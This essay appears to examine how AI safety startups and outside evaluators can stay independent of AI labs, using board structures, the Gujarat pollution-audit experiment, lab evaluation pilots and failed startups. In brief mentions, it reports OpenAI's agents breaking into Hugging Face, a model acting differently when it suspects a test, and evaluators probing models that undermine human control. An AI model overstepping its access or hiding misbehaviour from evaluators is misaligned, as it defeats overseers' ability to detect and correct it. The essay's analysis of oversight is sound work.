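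The Trust has not yet fought management in public, so the best evidence about it comes from its documents. In early October, some of the most important were still secret. loops noted that Anthropic hadn't published the trust agreement, which presumably sets out how a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the Trust. The company must warn the trustees before it transfers a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of its shares changes hands. The warning gives them time to act through the directors they appoint, if those directors agree. In February 2026, Anthropic's board dropped the promise to pause after consulting the Trust.

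### Mission seats at Apollo and Luthien

A small company can reserve board seats for independent directors, even if it can't easily recruit a former central banker to a trust. When Apollo Research left its fiscal sponsor and became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in January 2026, it made the third and sixth board seats "mission seats". Their holders must be independent of the company and its funders, and they may put the mission ahead of everything else. PBC status helps protect them from investors' lawsuits if they do.

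The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and later led the forecasting project *AI 2027*. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he believed he would lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. His refusal is strong evidence that he won't give way for money.

But Kokotajlo has only one of three votes. Apollo will add the second mission seat only when the board reaches six members, so his share of the vote will shrink when it has four or five. At six, the two mission directors could still be outvoted four to two. They can question the chief executive, see what the company is planning, and resign in public if the other directors ignore them. A public resignation by Kokotajlo would badly damage a company that sells trust in its judgement. Apollo's announcement does not specify who can remove a mission director, and the company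 says it is still working on other safeguards.

Apollo also had to account for the research that donors had already paid for. If a charity's research is worth $5 million and a new company buys it for $1 million, the company's investors gain $4 million from donors who meant to support a charity. Apollo therefore hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted and paid the nonprofit that amount. The money stays with the nonprofit's mission, for example to build up the field of evaluations or support research on scheming. An outside valuation is much better than letting the founders name a price, but it is still partly a guess because the value of a testing method depends on how many customers will want it later.

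Apollo had told its donors since 2023 that it might become a company. More investors wanted to join its first round than it had room for, so it could be selective. Founders with one offer and two months of cash will find it harder to insist on a mission seat.

Luthien, a smaller startup that wants to sell safety products for coding agents, became a PBC in early 2026 because it was joining an accelerator that accepts only for-profit companies and found grants too slow. Its charter allows an outside "Mission Guardian" to elect one director. Luthien has put off filling the seat, with no deadline, so that the structure can change as the company grows. The empty seat offers no protection for now, because an investor could ask the founders to delete it and there is no guardian to object.

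Luthien's founders also get seven votes for each of their shares, while other shareholders get one, so the founders keep a majority of the votes as long as they own more than one eighth of the company. This protects the mission from investors, but only while the founders want to protect it. If they talk themselves into more profitable work, as Hobbhahn fears founders will, the other shareholders can't outvote them.

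### What happened to Ben & Jerry's

The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's has tested a protected board for far longer than any AI company. In 2000 its founders sold it to the consumer goods company Unilever, which agreed to unusual terms to beat other bidders. Unilever would own the company, but according to a court brief from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation (2026), a board with a majority of independent directors would look after its social mission. Unilever could appoint one member of that board.

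The arrangement largely held for about twenty years. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever sold the brand's rights in Israel to a local licensee, which kept selling there, and Ben & Jerry's and Unilever settled a lawsuit over the sale in 2022. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the next lawsuit, in which Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of censoring its statements on Gaza and President Trump and of removing a chief executive who supported its activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

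In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as a separate company called Magnum. Magnum then changed who could sit on the Ben & Jerry's board. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that a new nine-year limit counted years already served, which removed three directors, including the chair. By late January six of the eight members had left, and the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation said Magnum had also stopped funding it. ARY News' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* quotes a statement in which Magnum said it was fully committed to funding the foundation and that its changes were standard governance.

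On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the independent directors and the foundation had no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The merger agreement gave the board authority over parts of the business, but Castel found that its powers "are limited and outlined exhaustively" and don't include suing for the company (quoted in Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). He didn't decide whether Unilever had censored anyone.

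The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over payments they say Unilever missed. But five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors and said it would replace the foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen said in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) that the company had added the directors improperly. A spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. Even if the former directors win, their replacements may have run the board for years by then.

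A protected board can do a lot while the owner tolerates it, including things the owner finds embarrassing. It is much weaker once the owner decides to fight it, because the owner has the money, runs the business, and may be able to change the rules for board membership. Because the founders of Ben & Jerry's were selling the whole company, they could protect its mission only through promises from the buyer. The founders of a safety startup can instead write protections into its charter while they still own nearly all of it.

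### What founders can fix before they take investment

Delaware lets founders write stricter rules than its own into a company's charter. They can name a purpose specific enough to check, such as finding and publishing dangerous behaviour in frontier models, rather than "making AI safe", which could cover almost anything. The charter can require a yearly public report on the company's performance against an outside standard. A testing company might have to disclose how much staff time went into safety work and how much into contracts that make models more capable. Founders can also require a two-thirds vote, or the consent of an outside charity, to change the purpose.

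Outside guardians need a way to enforce all this. A charity that owns no shares can't sue under the PBC statute, so founders could give it some. If the charity started with 2%, the minimum needed to sue, and the company then sold 20% of itself in each of two funding rounds, the charity's stake would shrink to 1.28%. It would need to start with a little over 3% to still hold 2% after both rounds. Given what happened at Ben & Jerry's, founders should also put in writing that the guardian can sue in its own name, that the company must pay the guardian's legal costs, and that nobody can change the eligibility rules for mission directors without the guardian's consent.

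A charter can go further and treat a failure to balance purpose against profit as a breach of loyalty, so that directors might have to pay damages themselves. Few good candidates would join such a board, and those who did might avoid any decision that somebody could challenge. Every strict rule has a similar drawback. For example, a guardian with the power to stop a company from drifting from its purpose can also keep it from abandoning a bad first idea.

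Once a startup has investors, its founders will need their agreement to add legal safeguards. A new investor may also make weaker safeguards a condition of investing, as SoftBank did with OpenAI's restructuring. An outside guardian can refuse its consent, but only if it is willing to let the company lose the money and perhaps close.

A startup's charter cannot bind its customers. Rules on conflicts of interest can limit what a lab asks for while its contract lasts, but a lab that dislikes a report can let the contract expire without breaking any rule. Even an entirely independent board would then have to replace the income. A cash reserve would give the startup time to look for other work. Its founders could also use the charter to cap each customer's share of income at a quarter, but with so few frontier labs to sell to, that cap might keep the company small.

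## Whether evaluators paid by AI companies can be independent

A lab that pays for an evaluation chooses the evaluator, decides what the evaluator may see, and can hire a different one next time. This gives the lab some influence over the report even if nobody there asks for anything improper. Labs may send fewer invitations to an evaluator known for harsh reports, and an evaluator that has three days with a model will find less than one that has three months.

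Suppose a lab pays an evaluator $2 million a year, and the evaluator thinks the chance of renewal is 90% after a reassuring report and 60% after a damaging one. Publishing the damaging report then costs the evaluator $600,000 on average. Many evaluators would publish anyway. But the same pressure applies to much smaller decisions, such as whether to run one more test or how to word the summary, and people can easily make those in a customer's favour without noticing.

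Most people who evaluate frontier models took the job because they worry about AI, so they may resist this pressure. The best evidence on how much the pressure matters comes from a very different industry.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Even so, the factories, the auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable, and an audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have.

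In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator, covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new auditing system and left the rest under the old one. To check the auditors' readings, they sent engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.

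| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees ($480) | 45,000 rupees ($900) |
| Re-checks | None that auditors knew about | Engineers repeated a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |
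| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | About 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. For dust from boiler chimneys, they reported that 93% of plants met the limit, with 73% of plants just below it. When the engineers measured the dust themselves, 59% of their readings were over the limit.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants they had been randomly assigned to, so the difference came from the arrangement rather than the auditors' characters. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much the readings vary). It fell most at the dirtiest plants, presumably because their managers realised that the regulator would now get accurate reports.

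Duflo and colleagues made all their changes at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Gujarat's auditors were selling a cheap formality, whereas an AI evaluator that invented results would risk the reputation it depends on. An AI evaluator is more likely to test too little or leave something out, which is harder to catch than a made-up number.

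A valuable reputation doesn't remove the problem, however. Companies that issue bonds often pay a credit rating agency to judge how safe the bonds are, and the large agencies have valuable reputations to lose. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings the same companies received from an agency paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The gap between the two sets of ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

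### Apollo's rules for paid work

Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a fair market price but refuses any payment that depends on the outcome. It takes no separate grants or investments from an organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a lab stay out of evaluations of that lab. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

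Charging the labs has some merit, since they can easily afford it and donors can then spend their money on something else. The rules also prevent the most obvious abuses. But a ban on payment that depends on the outcome covers only the current contract. In the example of the $2 million customer, the evaluator could follow all four rules and still expect to lose $600,000 by publishing. A fifth rule, requiring Apollo to publish the share of its income from each lab, could help readers judge this risk.

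Labs also decide how long evaluators can test a model. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of those days.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, Apollo Research announced a pilot in which six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened while OpenAI staff were using the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

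Apollo will publish two reports. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and may explain how each restriction affected its conclusions.

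Critics think this falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That could easily discourage employees from reporting problems. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

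By early December, Apollo was saying publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Apollo's willingness to disclose the limits while working inside the company is a good sign for its independence. Its right to describe them is also valuable, because otherwise readers couldn't tell whether an evaluator had looked and found nothing or hadn't been allowed to look.

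An AI company can keep some control over an evaluation even when the evaluator refuses payment. Transluce, a nonprofit in the same programme, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI still approves the staff, decides on each request for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

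Taking no money therefore didn't get Transluce obviously better terms than Apollo, but Transluce has no fee to lose. For an evaluator that wants to study unreleased models, losing access may be as serious as losing a contract. Goodfire, which is also in the programme, works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its independence matters less.

### METR takes no fees but needs access

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has gone furthest in refusing the labs' money. METR says on its website that it hasn't accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. Most of its funding comes from donations, and it also has a small contract from the European AI Office. It does accept access to models and "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the labs' models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. A lab could therefore still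 hurt METR by withdrawing the free tokens, which would raise its costs.

Because METR refuses fees from AI companies, its donors have to pay for expensive staff. METR has to judge increasingly complicated arguments about how labs train and safeguard their models, and many of the people who can do that could work at a lab instead. Elizabeth Barnes of METR explained that it has to compete directly with the labs for staff. The wealth of some of METR's donors may itself depend on AI companies.

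METR's early work shows how much a lab can restrict an evaluator even when it pays no fee. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* asks people not to describe its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. METR had signed confidentiality agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and didn't have enough access for a proper evaluation. Some restrictions remain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI paid it nothing but could still block publication, because the company's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, which is much better than hiding it.

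In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. In the update, Anthropic also argued that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A small company that earns most of its income from labs would struggle to meet that standard.

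Five days later METR published a critical review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. It had also seen examples missing from the public version, which made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without them, METR would have reached a more favourable conclusion.

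On 5 November METR followed this with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI in the research. NPR reported that the assessment raised concerns about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

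Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for a company worried about the pace of AI, but a company that wanted to keep its methods from competitors could give the same reason. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered, and they have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see. Five days after the assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated research. METR's work may have influenced that conclusion, but Anthropic gave its own grounds for it.

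Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also objects that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

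*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for being too close to the effective altruism movement. These critics may fear that evaluators will exaggerate the danger of AI, while Gyges fears that they will go easy on a friendly lab. Close social ties in a small field could produce either bias.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published a common standard, AEF-1, to address some of these problems. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard has large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs at a lab, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also thinks it can't stop evaluators from softening a report in the hope that the lab will invite them back. OpenAI has added conflict disclosures and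 cool-off periods to its own programme, which could help with the job offers, but disclosure won't do much to stop evaluators from softening reports to keep their access.

METR's two reviews of Anthropic are better evidence about METR's independence than its staff's friendships are. METR published serious criticism of Anthropic within weeks of getting access, even though Anthropic controlled that access. But METR was in an unusually strong position because Amodei had named it in a widely read essay as an example of the evaluators labs should let in. Ending its access would have embarrassed Anthropic. A company could much more easily drop a new evaluator that few people have heard of.

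### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Funding can also undermine trust in a result that nobody has shown to be wrong. In November 2024, Epoch AI, the research group that Mechanize's founders came from, released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very difficult mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

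The dispute broke out in January 2025, when it emerged that some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train its models on them, and was preparing a separate set whose solutions it would keep to itself. Besiroglu, then at Epoch, said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the funding earlier. He admitted that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors.

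Nobody has produced public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI may have tested a more powerful version, with more computing power and a somewhat different set of problems, so the gap between the two scores doesn't show that OpenAI's was false. But because OpenAI had seen the answers, people who already distrusted it had no good reason to accept its score. Epoch could have avoided most of this problem by announcing the funding at the start and not giving OpenAI the solutions.

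Epoch now relies mainly on donors. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists two grants from Coefficient Giving: $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, and $70,000 for FrontierMath in March 2025, two months after the dispute. The small size of the FrontierMath grant suggests that a foundation could have supported a good deal of work on a benchmark for a sum that was minor compared with the damage the dispute did to Epoch's credibility.

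### Insurers

An insurer such as AIUC also judges AI systems for customers who pay it. But it loses money if it is too lenient, whereas Apollo and METR would not owe anyone money if they missed a dangerous fault. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use AI agents, and the average claim is $1 million. If careless audits raise the share of businesses with a claim from 1% to 2% a year, the insurer pays out an extra $10 million a year.

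This works well for ordinary failures, because insurers receive claims often enough to discover their mistakes, but badly for disasters, because policies cap what the insurer pays. If an agent causes $5 billion of damage and the policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer bears 1% of the loss and has no financial reason to worry about the rest. Once an accident is large enough to bankrupt the insurer, a larger one costs it no more. An insurer that passes most of its risk on to other insurers has even less reason to test carefully.

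Competition makes it harder for insurers to price rare disasters. An insurer that charges an extra $10,000 a year for a danger that hasn't happened will lose customers to one that ignores it, and the cheaper insurer will look better every year until the disaster comes. Insurers also mostly see AI that businesses already use, so a model that a lab tests in secret may never appear on any policy.

### Making audits compulsory

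Until now, labs have mostly given evaluators access voluntarily. Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. But Illinois is the first American state to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

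The law stops labs from skipping audits, and it guarantees customers for safety startups that can do the work. But Gujarat's audits were compulsory too. A factory that failed to submit one could lose its water and electricity, and auditors still invented readings. If AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, a legal requirement could even make the conflict of interest worse. A lab may hire an evaluator voluntarily because it wants to learn something, but if the law requires the audit, it may only want to pass.

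Pooled pay would be the easiest of the Gujarat experiment's changes to copy. If five labs each paid $20 million a year into a common fund, it would have $100 million a year to spend on evaluators. Someone other than the labs would have to run the fund, and the law would have to set the payments, or the labs could cut them after a year of unfavorable reports. The experiment didn't test whether labs would accept this, because the researchers raised the money for Gujarat's pool themselves.

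Random assignment would be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all trained to take the same measurements. AI has only a few strong evaluators and they specialise, so a random draw could send experts on hacking to look for a model's hidden aims. A public body could instead choose at random among the evaluators qualified for each job, or assign one itself. Either method would stop the lab from picking a lenient evaluator or turning down a strict one, which is the purpose of random assignment. Labs would reasonably want to check evaluators' staff for security risks, as OpenAI does with Transluce's, but an unlimited right to reject people would let labs turn away strict evaluators again.

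Re-checks by a second team would probably do the most good, but they are the hardest to design. Two teams can measure pollution from the same chimney and compare numbers. Some AI tests could be checked the same way. A lab could keep an exact copy of the tested model, and a second team could repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests. But a conclusion such as "the risk is low" has no number to compare, and two honest teams might disagree about it or make the same mistake. When Apollo Research tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the model misbehaved less than earlier models but mentioned much more often that it might be in a test. This made Apollo less confident in the improvement, and repeating the test wouldn't have resolved that doubt.

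Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman that may suit AI better, in which whoever pays for the monitoring secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could ask researchers to train a model with a hidden fault, then give it to evaluators along with several normal models. Over ten such tests, an evaluator that found eight of the faults would have shown some skill, and the regulator could pay it more than one that found three. A good score would not prove that an evaluator could find real faults, which may be harder to find than planted ones.

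Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their system supported one another. A factory can still bribe auditors if the fund pays them more but nobody checks their work, and even auditors who are checked benefit from being known as lenient if factories choose them. If lawmakers created a common fund for AI audits and changed nothing else, that would be an improvement, but they couldn't expect anything like an 80% fall in false reports.

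The regulator in Gujarat also acted on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cited about a quarter of the plants for violations and cut off utilities to about a tenth, so factories had good reason to fear an accurate report. AI labs mostly decide what to do about an evaluator's findings, and some want time to act before anyone else hears. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles include a period for fixing problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less so for evidence that the company should stop training a model. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that work inside the labs may achieve little if the findings have little influence on their decisions.

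Evaluators can change some of their own incentives without waiting for a law. In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to charge upfront for their ratings, so that they would be paid even if the customer disliked the result. An evaluation startup could ask a lab for a nonrefundable payment covering three years. The $2 million-a-year customer would pay $6 million at the start, and a damaging report in the first year would cost the evaluator nothing until the contract came up for renewal.

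## How often founding works and what difference the founder makes

A safety company with a good product and a strong charter still achieves little if it closes within a year or if a bigger company was about to release the same product. Two founders have written frank accounts of their failed startups, both of which lost ground to much larger companies.

### Coordinal Research

Coordinal Research set out to automate safety research. A researcher would ask its software to repeat a published experiment with one change, and AI agents would write the code, run the experiment and return a report. Ronak Mehta, who started it, expected AI to speed up research whatever he did and wanted safety researchers to benefit sooner. In early 2025 he teamed up with Jacques Thibodeau, who was still debating in public whether such a company could do more good than harm.

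Mehta and Thibodeau's grant applications failed, but they raised $125,000 through a SAFE. Mehta later wrote that more than half of such a sum goes to computing and contractors, and that the rest covers two salaries in the San Francisco area for at most six months. He and Thibodeau parted in October 2025, and he parted from a second cofounder in January 2026.

Mehta then made a last attempt to prove that the idea worked. He ran his system on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches METR's own solution. Over a month, using about $30,000 of computing, he raised the average score from 0.547 to 1.624 after removing outliers. He used Claude Sonnet 4 throughout, so the gain came from his software. The average slightly overstates the system's performance, since it clearly beat METR's solution on only three of the seven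 tasks.

The product was much further from ready. When Mehta showed it to a friend in February, the friend couldn't work out how to use it. In April, Coefficient Giving turned down his $1 million budget for the next year, citing too little research experience. By then he was burned out and had mostly moved on.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had gained many of the features Mehta had built, including running several agents side by side. Newer models also matched or beat his benchmark results. In its original pitch, Coordinal Research had listed four likely causes of failure: models that were too weak, a shortage of computing power, sceptical researchers, and the risk of advancing AI capabilities. It didn't mention that models might improve so fast that a lab's own product would replace Coordinal's, or that the founders might split up.

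Safety researchers eventually got faster tools, but so did everyone else. Coordinal had planned to share its system only with vetted alignment researchers, which would have given them an advantage over people working on capabilities, but only until Claude Code caught up.

Mehta joined the AI safety stream of 5050, a programme for new founders run by the venture firm Fifty Years. He says everyone in the stream discovered that most of the for-profit safety work investors would fund was "security middleware", software that sits between AI models and a business's other systems and checks what passes through. Founders who wanted to do something else had to look for grants, and he found there was effectively one big grant funder to convince.

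### AISafety.com

An earlier startup, AISafety.com, failed for some of the same reasons. Søren Elverlin left a comfortable software job and began working on it with three colleagues in late 2021. They planned to use GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to automate office work for customers, who would supply data for alignment research in return.

Elverlin suspected that models like GPT-3 couldn't reason strategically, which would affect how soon they became dangerous. For example, if a customer wants delivery by a date the supplier will just miss, an employee might bend the usual procedure to win a very profitable order. The team couldn't get GPT-3 to do this.

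He gave the company a 20% chance of success, put in about $55,000 of his own money and took no salary. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, added $50,000. The first customer paid $1,300 a month for software that checked Word documents and was very satisfied, but the work produced none of the data the company existed to collect.

A larger project to sort and assign emails was supposed to provide that data. But the customer's own automation department started a competing project, and the manager in charge of buying stalled for a month. Microsoft was also preparing to build language models into Office. Then experiments with GPT-4 suggested that GPT-3 had been too weak at the task, so there was probably nothing interesting left to find. Elverlin stopped in April 2023, after 18 months.

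Elverlin had kept the company as quiet as possible to avoid advancing AI capabilities, which made it much harder to raise money and find customers. A commenter suggested that he could have started by doing the customer's work by hand to see whether anyone would buy the service. Elverlin agreed that this might have let the company fail sooner, which he now considers highly desirable.

### What incubators report

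About a fifth of new US business establishments close within a year and about half within five, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Survival is a low standard for a company with investors. The investment firm Correlation Ventures looked at more than 21,000 venture financings from 2004 to 2013 and found that about 65% had returned less than the investors put in, and only about 4% had returned ten times as much or more.

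Safety startups are too few and too young for comparable figures, so the best available evidence comes from incubators, programmes that help people start organisations. Catalyze's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* is especially useful because it set a target in advance that at least 30% of its organisations would each raise more than $1 million within a year. Catalyze reports that more than 200 people applied. Eleven organisations took part in the winter of 2024–25, so at least four would have had to raise that much to meet the target.

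A few months after the programme, Catalyze highlighted three promising organisations. Luthien had raised nearly $190,000 through Catalyze's network of funders, Coordinal $110,000, and Wiser Human, a nonprofit that models threats from AI agents, $15,000. Together they had raised less than a third of what Catalyze hoped each successful organisation would raise. This doesn't show that Catalyze missed its target, because the year wasn't over and the organisations may have raised money elsewhere.

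Coordinal, which combined two of the original 11, has since stopped. Luthien's founder, Jai Dhyani, now runs a different project, Separatrix, and describes Luthien as previous work. Dhyani had found grants too slow for Luthien, but has returned to donors for at least some of Separatrix's funding, which includes about $205,000 in donations through Manifund.

Participants told Catalyze that the programme had either made their organisation possible or sped it up by an average of 11 months. Mehta said he couldn't imagine Coordinal existing without the programme. He may well be right, but a company can owe its existence to an incubator and still make little difference to anyone else.

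Seldon Labs, a for-profit accelerator, reports better results. Companies in its first group, which included Andon Labs, together raised more than $10 million and won contracts with xAI and Anthropic. When a reader asked how much of this would have happened anyway, cofounder Esben Kran said Seldon was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment, which is less than 6% of the total. He also said Seldon made one company's funding round succeed and blocked a predatory investor who he thought might have had a 40% chance of destroying another company's mission. These effects could easily matter more than the direct investment, but Kran is estimating his own accelerator's influence.

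BlueDot's *Incubator Week* reports that 50 past participants have raised more than $10 million in outside funding. That averages more than $200,000 each, but a single large round could account for most of the total. It doesn't say how many participants founded nothing or shut down their startups. In BlueDot's first attempt, seven people spent five days in its office, and by the end of the first day the organisers could tell that none of them would start something together. BlueDot now asks people to bring a potential cofounder with them.

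Catalyze had also hoped to match cofounders, but seven of the first ten organisations it lists from its pilot had only one founder. Mehta's experience suggests that a hurried match can be hard to undo. He thinks both his splits with cofounders were right and should have come sooner. He also thinks founders look for partners partly because funders expect them to.

The larger programmes cover much more than AI safety. *Backing great scientists to build world-changing companies with Fifty Years*, from the British government research funder ARIA, reports that 86 scientists and engineers in the British version of 5050 founded 26 companies and raised more than £7.75 million, across fields that include robotics and immunology. The programme also advertises that 96% of its alumni's companies succeed in raising money, which Coordinal also did.

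Adding these totals would count some companies more than once. Luthien went through both Catalyze and Seldon, and Coordinal went through Catalyze and 5050. TamperSec, which makes hardware that detects tampering with AI chips, credits Catalyze, two other supporters, and def/acc, a programme at the company builder Entrepreneur First. Clifford (2024), in *Introducing def/acc at EF*, presented the programme as a way to start companies that build defensive technology. If TamperSec does well, several programmes can fairly list the same success.

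### Failures that nobody counts

Lists of existing organisations make founding look safer than it is. People compiling them start with the organisations they have heard of, and they probably never heard of a project that closed after four months. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 70 technical AI safety organisations, of which 67 were still active. The implied survival rate of 96%, far better than for ordinary businesses, is therefore likely to be too high.

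*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, by someone who spent weeks mapping the field in 2026, describes a great many websites whose creators "got excited one weekend" and then did nothing further. The sites typically have a statement about the importance of the problem and a contact address. If the full list contained 70 known organisations and 60 forgotten ones, and all the forgotten ones had closed, the survival rate would be 52%.

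This also weakens Mawby and Landes's argument that other people can learn from a company's failure. A company whose founders quietly take other jobs can attract as little notice as an unread paper. Coordinal went into hibernation rather than bankruptcy, with its SAFE still in force, and outsiders know why only because Mehta chose to tell them.

Arkose, a nonprofit that helped experienced machine-learning professionals move into safety work, also publicly announced that it was closing for lack of funding. It had spoken to 311 people, 78% of whom said their first call had sped up their involvement. A commenter regretted that funders so rarely explain their decisions. Customers don't always explain their decisions either, and Elverlin had to deduce that his customers had chosen the internal project.

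Even a well-documented failure can be hard to interpret. Coordinal ran out of money, its founders split up, its interface confused people, and a lab shipped a competing product. This account is consistent with the idea being bad, but also with the idea needing $1 million and a designer.

### Whether someone else would build it

Many people doubt that safety startups make much difference even when they succeed. If a product is profitable, they argue, labs or ordinary entrepreneurs will build it, so people who care about safety should work on whatever the market won't pay for. Mehta came away from Coordinal with a similar view, that labs and the makers of big agent frameworks will build most safety tools by default, and faster than an outsider can.

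In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn grants some merit to the objection that the market would supply these products anyway, but replies that somebody often has to create a market. He distinguishes products that people would buy if they existed from products so obviously necessary that several companies are bound to make them. He thinks AGI safety products are much closer to the first kind and would take years to appear by default. He also hopes that companies founded by people who care about the risks will set standards for later ones.

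Mawby and Landes give examples from ordinary software. People had been paying online since the 1990s, but Stripe, founded in 2010, made it easy for developers to accept payments. Slack started in 2013, decades after online messaging became widely available. They add that a safety product arriving six months early could still matter a great deal if dangerous AI is close.
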